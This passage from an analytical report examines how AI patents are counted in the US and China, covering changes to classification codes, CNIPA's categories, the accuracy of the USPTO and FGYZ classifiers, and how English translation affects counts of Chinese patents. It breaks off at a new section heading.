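A search that worked in 2019 can now miss patents because the classification codes have changed. WIPO's index uses G06K 9 for image recognition, G06F 17/27 for natural language processing and G06N 99/005 for machine learning. These subjects have since moved to G06V, G06F 40 and G06N 20, respectively. New patents carry the new codes, so the old search finds fewer of them, and the count may fall even if inventors file as many as before.

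Such changes are frequent. A new edition of the IPC usually appears each January, and new versions of the CPC came out four times a year in 2022 and 2023. CNIPA moved to the 2026 edition of the IPC on January 1, 2026, according to a notice from XJTLU, a university in Suzhou. That edition changed 1,615 codes, of which 517 were new and 206 were deleted.

Patent offices also reclassify older documents, but a database may hold a mix of old and new codes for several years, and the mix can differ between countries. If American records have moved to G06V while some Chinese records remain under G06K 9, a search for either code alone will undercount one country relative to the other. Searching for both codes avoids this, as long as the analyst removes duplicates. The download date also matters, because the same patent can have different codes a year later.

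### China's official categories

The Chinese government has its own definitions of AI patents. The most detailed is CNIPA's *关键数字技术专利分类体系（2023）* (2023), a classification system for patents in key digital technologies. It covers AI, high-end chips, quantum information, the internet of things, blockchain, the industrial internet and the metaverse. CNIPA designed it for monitoring patent statistics and wants it to support international comparisons.

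The AI part has three main branches, for hardware, general technologies and key technologies, which divide into 14 second-level and then 27 third-level branches. Each branch combines IPC codes with keywords, and CNIPA tells users to remove duplicates when a patent fits more than one. The codes come from 47 IPC subclasses, so the system covers far more than G06N.

This resembles the WIPO and OECD searches in form but differs in content. The table below compares a few subjects with WIPO's categories and the eight categories in the USPTO's AIPD.

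| Subject | CNIPA | WIPO | USPTO (AIPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Own branch | Technique | Own category |
| Planning and control | No branch | Functional applications | Own category |
| Augmented reality | Own branch | Part of computer vision | No category |
| Human–computer interaction | Own branch | Application field | No category |
| Quantum computing | Own branch | No category | No category |

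The lack of a branch for planning and control lowers CNIPA's count, because this is the biggest category in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. Some planning and control patents might be counted under other branches, such as machine learning or swarm intelligence, but many probably would not.

Human–computer interaction has the opposite effect. WIPO treats it as a field in which people apply AI, while CNIPA treats it as an AI technology, with branches for voice, gesture, body movement and brain–computer interfaces. A glove that tracks a player's fingers might therefore count as AI in China's statistics even if no part of it learns from data. CNIPA's classification also has a branch for identifying people by their DNA, with codes for biochemical tests.

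The hardware branch is similarly broad. One subdivision covers FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The codes for that subdivision include one for industrial program control, and the keywords are names for the chip. Read literally, the rule would count a machine-tool controller with an FPGA as AI hardware, whatever the controller does. FPGAs and graphics processors also appear under high-end chips, so adding the AI total to the chip total would count some patents twice.

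An outside analyst could apply CNIPA's system to American patents, because they also carry IPC codes. But the keywords are in Chinese, and each English translation would widen or narrow the search. Most of CNIPA's keyword lists also end with the Chinese word for "and so on", so two analysts who follow the published system could choose different terms and get different totals, even from the same Chinese patents.

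A second official table, the *数字经济核心产业分类与国际专利分类参照关系表（2023）* (2023), matches the core industries of China's digital economy to IPC codes but has no separate industry for AI. G06N appears under basic software, information systems integration, and digital research and development. The description of the category for building "new technology infrastructure" includes AI, but the category's codes cover subjects such as navigation, industrial control and wireless networks, and do not include G06N. An analyst therefore can't count AI patents by adding up these industries.

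CNIPA publishes totals for AI alone. It reported 378,000 valid AI invention patents at the end of 2023, according to Xinhua's *China owns 378,000 AI patents, rising faster than global average* (2024). "Valid" means still in force, so the figure counts patents granted over many years and is not comparable with the number granted in 2023.

Other official figures combine AI with neighboring technologies. In July 2026, a deputy head of CNIPA said that next-generation information technology accounted for 16.5% of China's valid invention patents (Zhang, 2026, *Next-gen tech drives 16.5% of China's invention patents*). That category includes the internet, cloud computing and big data as well as AI. The percentage is close to the 16.6% of American patents that the AIPD flagged as AI in 2019, but the two figures measure different things.

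## How accurately do machine-learning classifiers find AI in US patents?

On US documents outside its training data, the USPTO's first AI classifier was wrong about more than half of the documents it flagged as AI and missed more than half of the real AI documents. The FGYZ classifier, which Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu built for *AI Patents in the United States and China*, has much higher published scores, but on an easier test. Both classifiers also depend on human judgments of what counts as AI, and even examiners who specialize in the field often disagree.

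### How the USPTO made its training examples

Training a classifier requires examples of documents that are about AI and documents that are not. In a supplement to the USPTO's report *Inventing AI* (not the IFI CLAIMS report of the same name), Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) explain how the office assembled these examples. Their method became the basis of the AIPD, which the office released in 2021 and which covers both granted patents and published applications.

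The team split AI into eight fields: machine learning, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through random variation and selection. They trained one classifier for each field and counted a document as AI if any of the eight flagged it.

The positive examples, or seed set, came from narrow searches. In most fields, a document qualified only if it fell in that field under all four of the CPC, the IPC, an older American classification system and a commercial index. Machine learning had 959 seeds and evolutionary computation had only 82.

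The negative examples, or anti-seeds, had to be unrelated to the field. For machine learning, the team started from the 959 seeds and found 61,079 documents closely tied to them through patent families, citations or classification codes. Family and citation links from that group led to another 470,598. The team excluded all of these and drew 15,000 anti-seeds at random from the remaining 11.2 million documents.

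This procedure trains the classifier only on obvious AI and obvious non-AI patents, but the classifier must then sort the difficult cases in between. The Shenzhen firm's crack detector, for example, would probably be in neither training set. Its codes for image analysis and materials testing would keep it out of the narrow search, and its citations to neural-network patents would keep it out of the anti-seeds.

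The classifier first turns each word in the abstract and claims into a list of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A type of neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) then processes the words in order, updating a summary as it goes. The classifier combines its summaries of the abstract and the claims with the document's citations to calculate a probability, and flags the document if that probability is at least 50%.

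### The test on 368 documents

To check the results, USPTO examiners with experience in AI read 800 documents: 216 seeds, 216 anti-seeds, and 368 drawn at random from everything else. Only the 368 test the classifier on documents it was not trained on. Two examiners read each document, and another settled any disagreement.

| | Examiners: AI | Examiners: not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: AI | 15 | 22 |
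| Classifier: not AI | 25 | 306 |

The classifier flagged 37 documents, and 15 of them were AI, so its precision was 40.5%. It found 15 of the 40 AI documents, a recall of 37.5%. Both figures are rough because there were so few documents, with 95% confidence intervals of about 26% to 57% for precision and 24% to 53% for recall.

The classifier labeled 87% of the documents correctly, but this means little because most documents are not about AI. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 89% of the time.

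The classifier still came close to the right total, flagging 37 documents when the correct number was 40, because its false alarms and misses nearly canceled out. The AIPD could therefore give a roughly correct count of AI patents while misidentifying which ones they are. WIPO's search by codes and keywords flagged only six of the same documents. It raised only two false alarms but missed 36 of the 40 AI documents.

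### How often experts agree

The examiners' answers were uncertain too. The first two readers agreed that 31 of the 368 documents were AI and 253 were not, but disagreed about the other 84. The examiner who settled the disputes ruled that only nine of these were AI, which brought the total to 40. A more lenient examiner could have counted all 84 as AI, for a total of 115.

Measured against the final answers, the individual examiners had higher precision and recall than the classifier. Counting all 736 of their readings equally gives a precision of 48.6% (71 of 146) and a recall of 88.8% (71 of 80). Toole and colleagues report lower figures for the examiners, 34.8% and 81.6%, because their calculation counts each disputed document twice, once for each examiner, and each undisputed document only once. That weighting puts the examiners' precision below the classifier's.

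Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 if two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The examiners' readings of the 368 documents give a kappa of about 0.28. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (Erana and Finlayson, 2024) reports a much higher kappa of 0.81 for students who labeled difficult patents as AI or not AI. However, the students all worked in one laboratory and may have agreed because they shared an idea of what AI is, so their high agreement does not show that their labels were right.

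Obvious cases were easier to classify. The examiners accepted 199 of the 216 seeds as AI and 200 of the 216 anti-seeds as not AI. Even so, about 8% of the labels the classifier learned from were wrong by the examiners' standard.

### The 2023 update

Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, extended the dataset to 15.4 million documents published through 2023 and rebuilt the classifier. The new classifier uses BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text, which represents each word as a set of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Transformer" therefore has different numbers in a patent on power lines than in one on language models. The classifier no longer uses citations.

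The team also added harder training examples. A simpler program selected the documents it classified with the least confidence, graduate students labeled them, and the program updated after every ten labels. This produced 1,147 borderline documents, which the team weighted heavily in training because the seeds and anti-seeds far outnumbered them.

The training data also included the documents that the examiners had read, as long as both readers had agreed on the label. That probably improved the classifier, but nobody can now fairly score the new version on the 368 documents that revealed the old version's errors.

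Pairolero and colleagues instead looked at documents on which the two versions disagreed, of which there were plenty. At least one version flagged 2.63 million of the documents published through 2020, but both flagged only 45% of these. For AI as a whole, the team checked 30 disagreements among documents published in 2019:

| Version | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall |
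|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 update | 15 | 7 | 4 | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| Original | 4 | 4 | 15 | 50.0% | 21.1% |

The two rows mirror each other because the versions gave opposite answers on every document, so one was right whenever the other was wrong. The new version was right 19 times and the old one 11 times. Thirty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Results for individual fields strengthen the case for the new version, which did better in six of the seven fields with published results. The exception was AI hardware, where the old version was right on 20 of 30 documents.

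Pairolero and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound, because most of the borderline training documents came from 2018 and so resembled the 2019 test documents. The test left out every document on which the versions agreed, including the easy ones, so 68.2% and 78.9% are not the overall accuracy of the new AIPD.

A larger review gave worse results. Three reviewers each read 100 documents, drawn at random from those that only the new version flagged. They judged 38.7% of the 300 to be AI. One reviewer accepted 59% of their batch and another only 20%. Because the batches were random, luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, and most of it must come from the reviewers' different standards. Many patents describe software that receives a signal, processes it and controls a device, and people disagree about when such software counts as AI.

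These standards greatly affect the count. The new version flagged 1.11 million documents that the old one did not. If 20% of them are AI, they add about 220,000 to the true total, and if 59% are, they add about 660,000.

### The FGYZ classifier

Fang and his co-authors started from PatentSBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained first on patent text and then to predict CPC codes. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on seeds and anti-seeds from the AIPD. Like the USPTO, they trained a separate classifier for each of the eight fields.

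Each classifier turns the abstract and claims into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns that list into two scores, one for AI and one for everything else. The scores give a probability:

probability of AI = e^(AI score) ÷ (e^(AI score) + e^(other score))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and about 95% if the AI score is three points higher. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the probability of each example's correct label.

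The team kept a fifth of the examples for testing. The published percentages imply these results:

| Field | Seeds in test | Found | Anti-seeds in test | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | 155 | 130 | 621 | 5 |
| Planning and control | 78 | 74 | 313 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 71 | 68 | 285 | 0 |
| Vision | 51 | 51 | 203 | 5 |
| Natural language processing | 50 | 47 | 199 | 0 |
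| Knowledge processing | 41 | 39 | 165 | 1 |
| Speech | 40 | 40 | 161 | 1 |
| Evolutionary computation | 6 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| All | 492 | 449 | 1,973 | 14 |

The classifiers flagged 463 examples, of which 449 were seeds, so precision was 97.0%. There were 492 seeds in total, so recall was 91.3%. The evolutionary computation classifier found nothing, and the team left that field out of its counts.

The paper is unclear about whether the test examples were kept separate from tuning. The main text describes tuning the classifiers using only the training examples, but the appendix seems to describe choosing the best version of each classifier on the same fifth of the examples used for the final scores. That would make the scores slightly too high.

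### Why the two tests are not alike

*AI Patents in the United States and China* compares these scores with the original AIPD's 40.5% and 37.5%, and presents the difference as a large improvement. But the two sets of scores come from very different tests:

| | Original AIPD | FGYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Test documents | Random, from outside the seeds and anti-seeds | Seeds and anti-seeds kept out of training |
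| Source of the right answers | Examiners | Searches and random sampling |
| Share that are AI | 11% | 20% |
| Question | Is this AI in any field? | Is this AI in one given field? |

The old classifier also did very well on seeds and anti-seeds. In the seven fields that the FGYZ team kept, it identified 7,644 of 8,380 seeds, a recall of 91.2%. With four anti-seeds for every seed, as in the FGYZ test, the false-alarm rates that Toole and colleagues report would give it a precision of about 96%. Those scores almost match FGYZ's, but they overstate the old classifier's accuracy because it was trained on the same documents, whereas the FGYZ team kept its test examples out of training. On documents from outside the seed and anti-seed sets, the old classifier scored 40.5% and 37.5%.

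Erana and Finlayson measured the gap between easy and hard documents. They trained various classifiers on a mix of seeds, anti-seeds and borderline patents, and scored performance on each type of patent separately. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The original AIPD's design scored 0.82 on easy documents and 0.62 on hard ones. The classifier that did best on hard documents scored only 0.69 on them, against 0.91 on easy ones. They conclude that testing on seeds and anti-seeds alone gives a misleading view of performance.

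FGYZ had an F1 of 0.94 on its own test. A random patent is usually easier to judge than one picked for being borderline, so FGYZ's accuracy on US patents in general probably lies between its test score and the score it would get on hard cases. Testing it on the USPTO's 368 documents would allow a direct comparison with the original AIPD.

Searches and random sampling produced the seeds and anti-seeds, and examiners checked only 432 of them, although Fang and his co-authors call them "manually labeled". A classifier could therefore match these labels 97% of the time but agree with examiners less often. The searches for seeds also used classification codes, which PatentSBERTa had already learned to predict, so the classifier's score may partly reflect its ability to recognize how patents with certain codes are worded.

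The 40.5% and 37.5% are also out of date, since they describe the original AIPD and not the 2023 update. Pairolero and colleagues report scores for the update on examples kept out of training, although FGYZ write that it comes without test scores. Precision was 83% and recall 94% in machine learning, and 57% and 84% in knowledge processing. These scores are lower than FGYZ's in the same fields, but the update's test examples included borderline documents and a much higher proportion of non-AI ones. In a June 2026 summary of *AI Patents in the United States and China*, FGYZ repeat the 97% and 91% without mentioning that they come from seeds and anti-seeds.

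Better labels might help more than a better model. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, a team from China and the University of Maryland used CPC codes to clean up the labels before training its classifiers. The approach borrows from a technique that treats unlabeled documents as unknown rather than negative. The team reports that its classifiers substantially outperform the USPTO's.

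### Evidence from citations and vocabulary

Fang and his co-authors have other evidence that FGYZ improves on the AIPD. They sorted US patents into those that both classifiers flag as AI, those that only FGYZ flags, those that only the AIPD flags, and those that neither flags. They treated the patents that both flag as the most reliable examples of AI and asked whether FGYZ's extra patents resemble them more than the AIPD's extra patents do.

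The first comparison used citations. For two groups A and B, the team calculated:

R(A→B) = B's share of A's citations to other groups ÷ B's share of all patents outside A

If 30% of these citations go to B and B makes up 10% of the patents outside A, R is 3, so A cites B three times as often as expected by chance. The team averaged R with the same ratio for citations from B to A. In all seven fields, FGYZ's extra patents had stronger links to the reliable group than the AIPD's extra patents did. In most fields, FGYZ's extra patents also had weaker links to the patents that neither classifier flags.

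For the second comparison, the team counted how often each word appeared in each group's patents, giving less weight to words common in patents that neither classifier flags. FGYZ's extra patents were closer to the reliable group in every field except natural language processing.

This is reasonable evidence that AI patents make up a larger share of FGYZ's extra patents than of the AIPD's, but it doesn't show how much larger. If 60% of FGYZ's extra patents were AI and 30% of the AIPD's were, FGYZ would probably pass both tests, even though its precision on those patents would be far below 97%.

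The tests also favor typical patents. Two classifiers are most likely to agree on obvious AI, so the reliable group will contain few unusual uses of AI. A classifier that flags only patents with typical AI wording would do well, even if it missed a crop sprayer that uses a neural network to spot weeds. The vocabulary test is also partly circular, because FGYZ classifies patents by their words and so the patents it flags will tend to use AI vocabulary whether or not they involve AI.

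The team also points out that most of FGYZ's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The AIPD shows that this is weak evidence of accuracy, because when its two versions disagreed, one was often almost certain and wrong. In 42% of the disagreements over machine learning and 48% of those over speech, one version gave a probability of at least 90% and the other gave one at least 90 points lower.

### From accuracy scores to a corrected count

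An analyst can turn around the earlier formula for flagged patents to correct a classifier's total. Both sides of the first line count the AI patents that the classifier correctly flagged:

flagged count × precision = true count × recall

true count = flagged count × precision ÷ recall

For the 368 documents, this gives 37 × 0.405 ÷ 0.375 = 40, which is the correct total. When precision equals recall, the total needs no correction.

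At the usual threshold of 50%, the new AIPD flags about 1.5 times as many documents per year as the original did. It probably overcounts, because its recall is generally higher than its precision. Pairolero and colleagues adjusted it to match the original version's totals at a threshold of 35%, where the original's precision and recall on the 368 documents were equal and it therefore flagged the right number of them. The new version produced the same totals at a threshold of 81% for 2000 to 2014 and 90% from 2017 onward, and they suggest 86% as a compromise. The correction's reliability depends on those 368 documents, and matching the totals does not make the two versions flag the same patents.

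FGYZ flagged 876,668 of the 7.7 million patents that the USPTO granted from 1976 to 2023. If its published precision (0.970) and recall (0.913) held for all of those patents, the true number of AI patents would be 876,668 × 0.970 ÷ 0.913, or about 931,000. But those scores don't apply to the full set, even if the model classifies ordinary patents as well as it classifies seeds and anti-seeds.

One reason is that every patent goes through seven classifiers, and a single false alarm is enough to count it as AI. The 14 false alarms among 1,973 anti-seeds amount to 0.7%, but that is the average rate for one classifier. The vision classifier wrongly flagged five of 203, or 2.5%. The combined rate for all seven would be 2.5% if their mistakes fell on the same patents, and 5.1%, the sum of their rates, if no two made a mistake on the same patent. In the original AIPD, 3.6% of the anti-seeds were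 flagged by at least one classifier, which is between the highest rate for any field (2.8%) and the sum of its eight rates (6.5%).

The other reason is that precision falls when AI is rarer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patents. Seeds made up 20% of the FGYZ test. In the USPTO's random sample, 11% of the documents were AI. The table shows the precision that would result if recall stayed at 91.3%:

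| Share of non-AI patents wrongly flagged | Precision if 20% are AI | Precision if 10% are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (one classifier, on average) | 97% | 93% |
| 2.5% (seven classifiers, mistakes overlap) | 90% | 80% |
| 5.1% (seven classifiers, no overlap) | 82% | 66% |

The top left figure is the published 97%, and the others are for the same classifiers with the same error rates. These figures also imply that false alarms inflate the early years of a series the most, when AI patents were rarest, which makes growth look slower than it was.

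An analyst who knows the false-alarm rate can correct the count without knowing precision. Let T be the number of patents, N the number that are AI, r the recall and f the share of non-AI patents wrongly flagged. The flagged count M then has two parts, the AI patents found and the false alarms:

M = rN + f(T − N)

N = (M − fT) ÷ (r − f)

With 876,668 of 7.7 million patents flagged and a recall of 0.913, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% gives about 770,000 AI patents, and a rate of 5.1% gives about 560,000. Neither is a reliable estimate. The 2.5% rate, which is for vision, is based on five mistakes and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The anti-seeds were also chosen to be far from AI, so false alarms may be more common among ordinary patents, which would lower the corrected total. Misses may be more common among unusual AI patents, which would raise it. The corrected total could therefore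 be anywhere from well below the flagged count to somewhat above it, and the published test doesn't measure the error rates precisely enough to narrow that range.

Reading a random sample of patents would narrow this range. About 400 flagged patents would be enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points. Estimating recall would take more work, because the missed AI patents are scattered among millions that the classifier did not flag. Several people would also have to read each patent using a shared definition of AI, or the results could vary as widely as they did among the USPTO's three reviewers.

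## What changes when Chinese patents are read in English translation?

Translation can cause an English search or classifier to miss Chinese AI patents or to count other Chinese patents as AI. The first error lowers China's total and the second raises it, and there seems to be little published evidence on which effect is larger. Both matter for the FGYZ classifier because it builds on PatentSBERTa, a language model that works in English. US patents are already in English, so errors in database translations affect only the Chinese count.

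### Where the English text comes from

The same Chinese patent can have several English versions. CNIPA's website and Espacenet, the free database of the European Patent Office (EPO), both offer abstracts translated by people (EPO, *Where can I find English abstracts of Chinese patent documents?*). Both sites also provide machine translations of other parts of a document (EPO, *Where can I get an English machine translation of a Chinese patent*). Google Patents machine-translates documents that have only non-English text, though Google does not guarantee that its collection is complete.

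If the applicant also files in the United States, the American application contains another English version, which the applicant either wrote or paid a translator to write. Most Chinese patents have no US counterpart.

Commercial databases add further English versions of Chinese patents. CNFULL, a full-text database covering 1985 onward, starts with machine translations of titles and abstracts and replaces them with human translations about three months later. The claims remain machine-translated, according to CAS's *CNFULL (China (CN) Patents Full Text)* (2023). Software produced the text of some documents from page images, so a few characters may be wrong before translation begins. Clarivate, which runs the Derwent patent databases, first offered English titles, abstracts and claims for Chinese documents from 2007 and later extended this coverage back to 1985.

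IFI CLAIMS's *Translations* reports English claims for all 20.5 million Chinese records with claims filed from 2010 to 2019. The company uses Google Translate for other countries but gets its Chinese translations from a supplier it does not name.

| English version | Abstract | Claims | Chinese patents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIPA and Espacenet | Human translation | Machine translation | Invention patents and utility models |
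| Google Patents | Machine translation if there is no English text | Machine translation if there is no English text | Those in its collection |
| CNFULL | Machine, then human | Machine translation | 1985 onward |
| IFI CLAIMS | Supplier's translation | Supplier's translation | All records with claims filed 2010–2019 |
| American application | Applicant's text | Applicant's text | Only inventions also filed in the US |

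The English texts can change after publication. When IFI CLAIMS replaced its Chinese records, it warned customers that search results might differ over time (*Chinese Data Improvements*). Two analysts could therefore run the same search on the same patents a year apart and get different totals.

Databases do not always record how they obtained their English text. *ChemCLIR-Bench* (2026), a test of searching chemical patents across languages, reports that some claims and descriptions in Google's public patent data were labelled as machine-translated. The abstracts it used had no such label, and it could not establish whether their text was original or translated.

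### What is unknown about the FGYZ records

*AI Patents in the United States and China* says that its Chinese records include "standardized English-language abstracts and claims". It does not say who translated them, when, or whether a person or a machine did the work. "Standardized" could refer to the wording, the file format or both.

The translated abstracts and claims may also differ in quality. None of the databases described above mentions human translation of Chinese claims, and translating the claims of 5.4 million patents by hand would be very expensive. The FGYZ claims are therefore probably machine translations, while the abstracts could be human or machine translations.

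It is also unclear whether the Chinese patents from 2010 to 2023 were all translated by the same method. If older patents have worse translations, the classifier may miss a larger share of AI patents in the early years and so exaggerate later growth. Suppose that AI makes up a constant 10% of Chinese patents, but the classifier finds 60% of the AI patents in the older translations and 90% in the newer ones. Ignoring false positives, the measured AI share would rise from 6% to 9%.

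The paper reports a much larger rise in AI patents, from 3% of CNIPA's grants in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023. If missed patents alone explained that rise, recall in 2014 would have been about a seventh of its 2023 level. Better translation might explain some of the growth, but is very unlikely to explain most of it.

### Which errors add AI patents, and which remove them?

The Chinese word 智能 can mean "intelligent" or "smart". It forms the second half of 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", but it also appears in the names of many ordinary products, such as 智能手机 (smartphone) and 智能门锁 (smart door lock). Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple search for 智能 finds all three. Searching for the full term 人工智能 avoids this problem but misses AI patents that name only a specific technique, such as 神经网络 (neural network).

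The choice of English translation can affect which Chinese patents are counted as AI. IFI CLAIMS compares old and new translations of a Chinese application on information processing. The old version lists an "intelligent mobile phone" among the devices a user might have, and the new one changes this to "smart mobile phone". A search for "intelligent" would find only the old version. A classifier trained on American patents might also treat "intelligent" as stronger evidence of AI than it is in a Chinese patent, and so wrongly add patents to China's AI total.

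Inconsistent translation of technical terms mostly removes them. In 深度学习, "deep learning", the first two characters can mean "deep" or "depth" and the last two "learning" or "study". A literal translation could therefore be "depth study", which a search for "deep learning" would miss. Other terms cause similar trouble:

| Chinese term | Usual English | Another possible translation | Likely effect on an English search |
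|---|---|---|---|
| 深度学习 | deep learning | depth study | Removes AI patents |
| 图像识别 | image recognition | image identification | Removes AI patents |
| 智能体 | agent | intelligent body | Removes AI patents |
| 大模型 | large model | big model | Removes AI patents |
| 智能手机 | smartphone | intelligent mobile phone | Adds other patents |

Even a correct translation can cause a search to miss a patent, as the entry for 大模型 ("large model") shows. Chinese writers often use the term as shorthand for a large language model, so a translated patent may not contain the words "language model".

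The information-processing application also shows why some translation errors don't affect a search. One sentence in the new translation has other words where "network" should be in "convolutional neural network". The next sentence contains the full phrase, so a search of the full description would still find it. An abstract is much shorter and may use an important term only once, so a similar error there could cause a search to miss the application.

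A language model should handle small variations, such as "convolution neural network", better than a keyword search because it also uses the surrounding words. It may do less well when the translation gives a term a different meaning. For example, IFI CLAIMS's old translation of a patent on cloud storage uses "yun storage", leaving the Chinese word for "cloud" untranslated.

### Confusing patent types

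Some research papers also confuse utility models with utility patents. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) calls utility models "utility patent applications" in a footnote. A reader misled by the name could include utility models in China's total, though this would add few AI patents.

Machine translation can also make an invention application look like a utility model. IFI CLAIMS's old English text for an invention application on a water filter begins "This utility model claims", a phrase that the new translation omits. An analyst who used the old wording to exclude utility models would wrongly remove this invention.

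The letter at the end of the publication number identifies the type of patent document more reliably than the translated text does. An A marks a published invention application, and a U marks a utility model. Granted invention patents now have a B, although some older grants have a C.

### One company, several names

The way owners' names are translated usually does not change how many AI patents a country has, but it can change who seems to own them. Lenovo's Chinese name is 联想, or Lianxiang in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Roman letters. Its English name used to be Legend, so its patents could appear under Lianxiang, Legend or Lenovo, not counting the names of its subsidiaries. Similarly, Tsinghua University uses an older spelling of its name, which would be Qinghua in pinyin.

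Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2024) combined records from CNIPA and the EPO in *Creating the China Patent Dataset*. Nearly all the owners' names in the EPO data were in English, but more than three-quarters of those in the CNIPA data were in Chinese. The team translated the Chinese names with Google's software, then removed punctuation and legal endings such as "Ltd". They also removed Chinese cities and provinces from company names, so "Lenovo Beijing" became "Lenovo", but kept them for universities and hospitals, where place names often distinguish one institution from another.

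Cleaning the names reduced the number of distinct ones by about a fifth, from 2.41 million to 1.92 million. Many variants differed only in punctuation or a legal ending, so translation was not the only cause of the duplicates. Some duplicates probably remain, and the cleaning may have merged unrelated companies with similar names.

Splitting a company's patents among several names makes ownership look more widely spread than it is and can push the company down a ranking. Names can also affect an origin count if an analyst uses them to guess an owner's country. Lerner and colleagues used a machine-learning program to do this when the country was missing, but it was missing from only 911 of about 2.7 million owner records.

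### How good is patent translation?

The available tests mostly measure general translation quality rather than how well a search finds AI patents in translation. In *PatTransBench*, Su and Cheng (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on patent text. They had it translate Chinese passages from patent families and compared the results with the matching published English. The model scored about 40 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. A correct translation loses points if its wording differs from the published English, so the score is not the percentage of text translated correctly.

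The test covers AI poorly. Half of the 4,000 Chinese–English pairs are long passages, all from the first three of the IPC's eight sections, so none comes from section G, which contains computing. The short passages include 250 from section G, but that section also covers subjects such as optics and measurement. Su and Cheng had not yet asked people to judge the translations.

PatSnap, a patent data company that sells a translation service, has published a more relevant test. It checks whether a translation contains the expected English technical term, using 638 examples for accuracy and 377 for consistency. This is close to what a keyword search requires, although the test would also mark down valid synonyms. PatSnap's description of the test includes no scores for existing translation systems.

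*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate and broader test from the same company, includes 80 translation cases among eight types of patent task for AI agents. The best system averaged 38.4 across all eight types, but this average does not measure translation quality because it also includes tasks such as searching for earlier patents and drafting new ones.

None of these tests shows how many AI patents a classifier would gain or lose because of translation. A system could translate most sentences well but repeatedly mistranslate "deep learning", or produce clumsy sentences that still preserve every term the classifier needs.

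### Translate the patents or change the model?

An analyst can translate Chinese patents and use an English model, or apply a Chinese or multilingual model to the original text. Translation lets the analyst use existing English training examples, such as the AIPD's seeds and anti-seeds, and makes the results easier for English speakers to check. Working from the original avoids translation errors, but a multilingual model may be more accurate in one language than the other. With either method, a fair comparison requires labeled Chinese patents.

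Getting the original Chinese text can take some effort. Lerner and colleagues could use CNIPA's database only from inside China and with a national identity number. They took the text from there for all but 519,490 patents and used Google Patents for the rest. They compared about 1,000 of the Google texts with CNIPA's versions, and all of them matched.

Processing Chinese abstracts on a large scale is practical. Boeing and colleagues ran a multilingual language model on the abstract of every patent in CNIPA's database, though they were measuring the patents' importance, not identifying AI patents.

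In *DeepInnovation AI*, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a multilingual system for identifying AI patents worldwide. Their dataset, DeepInnovationAI, contains about 2.36 million AI patents from 1960 to 2020. The team first sorted patents with keywords and IPC codes, then gave titles and abstracts to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which labeled each patent as about AI or not. They used these labels to train classifiers based on BERT, a smaller language model that takes less computing power to run on millions of documents. They trained the final classifier on one million patents, half of them labeled as AI.

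The classifier agreed with 97.5% of the labels in a test set, but those labels came from GPT-4 and an earlier classifier. A separate set of 6,000 patents labeled by people gives a better idea of the classifier's accuracy. On that set, its precision was 80.7% and its recall 99.2%, so it found almost every AI patent but flagged about 23% more patents as AI than there actually were.

The error could be larger in ordinary use. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-AI patents in the hand-labeled set, but more than 40% of the patents in that set were AI patents. If the share were only 10%, the same error rates would mean that only about 40% of the patents it flagged were AI patents. The first sorting step should prevent some of these false positives by removing many unrelated patents.

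DeepInnovationAI doesn't show whether a multilingual approach solves the translation problem. Gong and colleagues give no separate results for Chinese and English patents and do not name a multilingual version of BERT. They also leave unclear whether the classifier read the Chinese patents' abstracts in Chinese or in English translation. If it read them in English, it would face the same translation errors as FGYZ.

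### Measuring the loss with patent families

Patent families offer a way to measure what translation does to the count. For the Shenzhen firm's invention, an analyst could run the same classifier on a database's English translation of the Chinese application and on the firm's own English application in the United States. Suppose the analyst does this for 1,000 families and gets these results:

| | Flagged in the applicant's English | Not flagged in the applicant's English |
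|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the translation | 160 | 10 |
| Not flagged in the translation | 40 | 790 |

The classifier flags 200 inventions in the applicants' English but only 170 in the translations. It no longer flags 40 of the original 200 and flags 10 new ones, a net loss of 15%. If the same loss applied to all the FGYZ data for 2023, correcting it would raise China's lead over the United States from 3.8 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. If translation had instead inflated China's count by 15%, the corrected lead would be about 3.3 to 1, so an error of this size in either direction would not change which country leads.

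The analyst should choose families that began with a Chinese filing. If the American application came first, the Chinese text is probably a translation from English, and translating it back may give unusually good results. The analyst should compare published applications rather than granted patents, because examiners at the two offices may require different changes to the claims.

Even then, some differences would come from the applicant, who may rewrite the claims to suit American rules. Comparing a professional translation of the same Chinese text with the database translation would show the effect of translation quality, and comparing it with the American application would mostly show the effect of rewriting. People who know both languages could then read the patents that the classifier labeled differently between versions and decide which label was right.

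Much of the necessary material already exists. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the EPO has used matching patent documents and sentences to train and test translation software. Su and Cheng's collection also comes from patent families, but they kept only pairs that two language models rated very similar. This filtering helps provide a good reference for testing a translator, but it could remove the bad translations that matter most here.

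Families filed abroad may not be typical, however, because applicants who pay to file in the United States may also write their Chinese applications more carefully. The analyst would also need a random sample of patents filed only in China. These have no English text from the applicant, so bilingual readers would have to judge the Chinese originals and compare their answers with the classifier's.

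## How do drafting rules and eligibility law shape the text and the number of patents?

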